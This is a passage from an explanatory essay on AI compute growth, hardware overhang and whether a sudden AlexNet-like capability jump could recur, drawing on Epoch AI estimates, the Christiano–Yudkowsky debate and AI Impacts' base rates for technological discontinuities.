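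| Chips | Equivalent in H100s | Largest 90-day run | Compared with Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 8 times |
| Five leading laboratories | 6.1 million | 1.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 28 times |
| All operating AI chips | 16 million | 3.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 74 times |

OpenAI would not do the run in the top row because about half of its chips were serving customers. Nobody could coordinate all the chips in the bottom row. The bottom row is still only 74 times the largest known run, whereas the limit in Epoch AI's simulation for 2012 was 200 million times AlexNet. This comparison is somewhat unfair because the simulation allowed unlimited spending on new cards, while the table counts only chips that existed.

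Better programming also offers smaller gains now. Krizhevsky's program had a 14-fold advantage per card over the IDSIA group's. Denain and Wu assume a utilisation of 15% to 35% for pretraining today. A laboratory at 30% can gain at most a factor of 3.3 by reaching full utilisation.

### Is any of this hardware idle?

Some AI computing capacity may be unused, though probably not for long. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) looks at Nvidia's newest chips, which made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. It estimates that if they all ran one large open model, they could produce 20 billion tokens a second for short requests but only 500 million for very long ones, which are typical of software agents. Demand was between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second, so the chips could probably have handled more short requests, but long ones may already have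 been competing for capacity.

Demand is growing about tenfold a year and supply 3.4-fold. At those rates, even a fivefold surplus at the end of 2025 would disappear in log 5 / log (10 / 3.4) ≈ 1.5 years, or by the middle of 2027. These estimates are very uncertain, but rising prices also suggest that demand is outgrowing supply. By May 2026, hourly GPU rental prices had risen about 30% since the start of the year.

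The hardware is also new. Juniewicz and You found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after roughly sixfold growth in 2023. At a steady 2.5-fold a year, 60% of all the AI computing power ever sold would be less than a year old (1 − 1 / 2.5). There is no equivalent today of the programmable gaming cards that had been on sale for five years by 2012.

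Fast hardware growth can make progress less smooth because the effects of neglecting a method add up quickly. If the amount of new hardware coming onto the market grows 2.5-fold a year, it would be about 16 times (2.5³) as large after a method had gone untried for three years. By comparison, the price-performance of Nvidia's top gaming cards took four years to rise 5.5-fold.

Computing speed understates the growth in capacity for some uses. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Jason Li, 2026) reports that capacity for running AI agents rose 4.6-fold, while computing speed at 8-bit precision rose only 2.6-fold. Agents read long inputs and write one token at a time, so how fast a chip fetches data from memory matters as much as how fast it does arithmetic. A forecaster who counted only FLOP/s would have underestimated that year's growth by a factor of 1.8. A forecaster who did the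 same in 2010 would have missed AlexNet's need for memory.

### Could a new method still find hardware ready for it?

The conditions that made 2012 sudden probably still hold, because people can move chips from one job to another. Krizhevsky trained his network on cards that Nvidia built for games, and a company that rents chips to run a chatbot can use many of them for a new kind of training.

AI companies' research budgets contain a reserve of this kind. Denain and Wu estimate that the final training runs of released models took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024. The share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public. The rest went on experiments, artificial training data and models that the companies never released. If OpenAI had found a much better method and moved its whole research computing budget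 to it, the final run could have been about ten times as large without any new chips.

Before 2010, when training compute doubled every 20 months, a tenfold jump equaled 5.5 years of ordinary growth. Epoch AI now estimates that training compute for leading language models grows about fivefold a year, so the same jump equals 1.4 years. On AI Impacts' measure, which expresses jumps in years of ordinary growth, some jumps that would once have stood out therefore no longer do. They are still hard for people who have to adapt to new abilities, since a government or a school does not react faster because the trend is steeper.

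The same budgets make it harder for a method to stay neglected. OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion in 2024 on research computing other than final training runs, whereas Krizhevsky had a year and two graphics cards. But we can't tell from the total how varied the experiments were. If most of them adjusted standard language models, other methods could still go untried, as deep networks did at ImageNet while well-equipped vision groups refined hand-designed features. The nearest recent parallel is reasoning models, which arrived in 2024 when companies scaled up reinforcement learning on hardware they mostly already had. Progress sped up, but the gains were spread over many months and several models.

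### The overhang debate of 2020

People who study AI risk had a version of this argument after GPT-3 came out. One side held that the world was already in a hardware overhang, meaning that companies could have built systems orders of magnitude more powerful than GPT-3 but had not realised it was worth doing. It expected GPT-3's obvious economic value to prompt projects a hundred times as large at companies such as Google and Facebook within months.

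Either company could easily have paid for a project a hundred times as large as GPT-3. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) cites a cost of at least $4.6 million for training GPT-3, so the larger project would have cost about half a billion dollars. But at fivefold growth a year, a hundredfold increase takes 2.9 years. The person who had made the argument later conceded that a hundredfold increase within 18 months looked very unlikely, but still gave a tenfold increase a substantial chance. They said their mistake was assuming that their own strong reaction to GPT-3 was typical. Others thought that nobody at the relevant companies truly believed in larger models or wanted to commit the resources.

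So in 2020, as in 2010, the means existed before anyone decided to use them. That delay has probably shortened, because the leading companies now believe in larger models and spend accordingly. They can still take over chips from other users. By the estimates above, the five leading laboratories used about 38% of the world's operating AI computing power at the end of 2025. Much of the rest ran recommendation systems, smaller companies' models and programs for biology or video.

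In an example from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of total computing power and grow a third faster than the world does, reaching about 80% within five years. After that, quadrupling their computing power every year would require the industry's investment to more than double annually, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Their room to increase their share is an overhang in a sense, but they would use it up gradually, through contracts that outsiders can mostly follow.

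### Who would benefit first from a better method?

Pilz and colleagues describe the link between money and results with a simple model. A developer invests i dollars. The function f_h converts dollars into FLOP, and the function f_a converts FLOP into performance p, such as a loss or an error rate:

p = f_a(f_h(i)).

Cheaper chips improve f_h and better methods improve f_a. Either improvement lowers the cost of reaching a given performance, so more people can reach it (the access effect). For example, training a network to 93% accuracy on ImageNet cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Either improvement also increases the performance a given budget buys, so those who already spend the most advance too (the performance effect).

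If everyone has the same methods, the biggest spender always reaches a new level of performance first and the others follow. Small developers catch up fully only when it reaches a ceiling, as it did with handwritten digits, where programs have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s.

AlexNet does not fit this form of the model, since Google had far more computing power in 2012 but the breakthrough came from two graphics cards. The Toronto group had a better f_a than anyone else. Suppose a laboratory with $10 million now finds a method that needs a tenth of the computation, so it matches what others get for $100 million. A company that spends $1 billion on the old method is still ahead, and no record falls. Once that company copies the method, it gets what would previously have cost $10 billion, and the record jumps. An outsider's discovery would first appear as a surprisingly low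 price for a familiar ability. ImageNet had no such leader in 2012, so the discovery and the record came at the same time.

Followers catch up quickly at present. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that models with downloadable weights had been four months behind the best closed ones since January. For cybersecurity, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the gap at six to seven months in October. Some of the speed comes from imitation. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had collected over 13 million exchanges with Claude to learn from. They also point out that a company can save effort just by learning that something is possible, the same advantage that survivors of a collapsed civilisation have in dynomight's scenario.

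### Does heavy investment prevent jumps?

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky have argued about this for years. Christiano expects competition to keep progress gradual in well-funded areas. If an ability is valuable, many people try to build it, and somebody will make money from a slightly worse version before anyone has a very good one. He expects jumps mainly where few people have tried, because the first serious effort collects all the easy gains. On this view, AlexNet was a jump because hardly anyone was working on large neural networks for photographs, and a repeat is unlikely at the centre of AI because companies now spend billions there.

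Yudkowsky expects jumps in more cases. He thinks funding does not supply a missing idea, and that a well-funded field can overlook for years something that one group sees. He also points to thresholds. In a nuclear reactor, a chain reaction dies out if each fission causes, on average, slightly less than one further fission, and grows exponentially if each causes slightly more. Human brains are a few times larger than chimpanzee brains and fairly similar in design, but only humans have travelled to the Moon. Smooth growth in inputs could therefore still lead to an abrupt change in what a system can do.

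Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for a near-term forecast they disagreed on, and in 2021 they discussed programs that prove theorems. Christiano thought such programs might be a useful early sign, because they show what large models can do without a multibillion-dollar investment. He planned to forecast by drawing roughly straight lines through published scores, but did not know how many easy gains were left before this neglected area caught up with the rest of language modelling. Yudkowsky was more optimistic, and gave at least a 16% chance that a program would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while Christiano gave less than 8%.

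The gold medals came in July 2025. Yudkowsky had given the event at least twice the probability Christiano had, so someone who had thought their views equally likely should now give Yudkowsky's view about 67% or a little more, which is a modest shift. The result also fits Christiano's general theory quite well, because theorem-proving was a neglected area catching up. Both men did better than the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament.

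Their main disagreement is about the economy. Christiano predicts that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, and neither doubling has happened yet.

### How often do technologies jump?

AI Impacts tried to find a base rate for sudden jumps. By 2020 it had examined 38 trends, including the speed of travel, the length of bridges and the power of explosives. It found ten events that each put a well-established trend more than 100 years ahead, and 53 smaller or less certain jumps. Of the 38 trends, 32% contained at least one of the large jumps. This is an upper bound for an ordinary technology, because AI Impacts mostly chose trends that somebody had suspected of jumping.

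On average, the trends had one large jump per thousand years of data. At that rate, someone who follows ten measures of AI progress for ten years should expect 10 × 10 × 0.001 = 0.1 large jumps. But AlexNet's lead was far too small to count as one, so the rate is of little use for predicting jumps of that size. It is better evidence against expecting a century of progress all at once.

Two of the ten large jumps are directly relevant to the dispute. Nuclear weapons were a huge jump even though they came from one of the most expensive research projects in history, because splitting atoms releases far more energy per kilogram than any chemical reaction. Yudkowsky would expect this kind of case, in which investment did not make progress smooth. The other jump was a ceramic superconductor that physicists discovered in 1987. It carried current without resistance at up to 93 degrees above absolute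 zero, compared with 23 degrees for the best material known before 1986. Physicists had studied superconductors for decades, but few had looked at copper oxides.

Like AlexNet, the superconductor came from an approach that few people were working on in a busy field. Christiano's condition therefore seems to work best when applied to individual methods rather than whole fields. By that standard, today's spending on AI offers less protection against a sudden jump than its size would lead us to expect.

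### Are early signs still visible?

Before AlexNet, anyone could read about the IDSIA group's records and the Toronto group's July result, and download Krizhevsky's earlier program. But people outside Toronto couldn't see that he was training a much larger network, because his work on two graphics cards in a bedroom produced no public record.

Today the situation is nearly the reverse. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the leading machines have more than 100,000 chips, cost billions of dollars and use as much power as a medium-sized city. OpenAI has disclosed that its data centres' capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give each country's share of the world's AI computing power since 2022, including 72% for the United States and about 10% for China. Results, however, have become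 harder to see. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen sources, who said that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and described a debate about keeping future models for internal use only.

Independent inspection only partly fills the gap. In October 2026, METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to a summary by Globaia, METR saw no clear bottleneck in algorithms, computation or data over the next 12 months, and considered the risk of even faster acceleration significant. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers.

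Secrecy can also make steady progress look like a jump to outsiders. Epoch AI's capability index was rising by 16.6 points a year before the autumn of 2026. If the leading company released nothing for a year while improving at that rate, its next release would raise the public record by about 17 points at once, more than three times the gain from Claude Fable 5.2.

Even full access might not be enough for a forecast, though. Mills reports that recent breakthroughs shocked researchers at the companies themselves.

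### What to watch

Several public figures bear on whether another sudden advance is likely.

| Indicator | Latest figure | What would make a jump more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Leading laboratories' share of AI computing power | About 38% (end of 2025) | A lower share, which leaves more chips to take over |
| Final runs' share of research computing | 10% to 23% at three companies | A lower share, which allows a larger sudden increase |
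| Computing power of new AI chips | 2.5-fold growth a year | Faster growth while a method goes untried |
| Lag of open models behind closed ones | Four months (early 2026) | A sudden widening, which could mean that one company has a method others lack |

Epoch AI (2026) found that AI chips' performance per dollar has risen by 49% a year since 2023, but in spurts, with almost no change until mid-2024 and then a doubling as buyers switched to a new generation. Such a spurt is not by itself evidence of a new trend. Epoch AI also reports that the record for the largest AI data centre has doubled in size every seven months since August 2024, so a new record is to be expected, but a site several times larger than that trend implies would be a surprise.

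None of these would have pointed to AlexNet, because it needed so little hardware. The useful sign in 2012 was the Toronto group's July result. A similar sign today would be a small model with an unfamiliar design that beats standard models trained with the same amount of computation, by a margin that grows as both get larger. A university could produce such a result, and it would probably still be made public.

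Progress inside companies leaves different evidence. Mills notes that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had resisted mathematicians for more than 150 years. The time until a public model can do comparable work will roughly show how far ahead the companies' internal models are.
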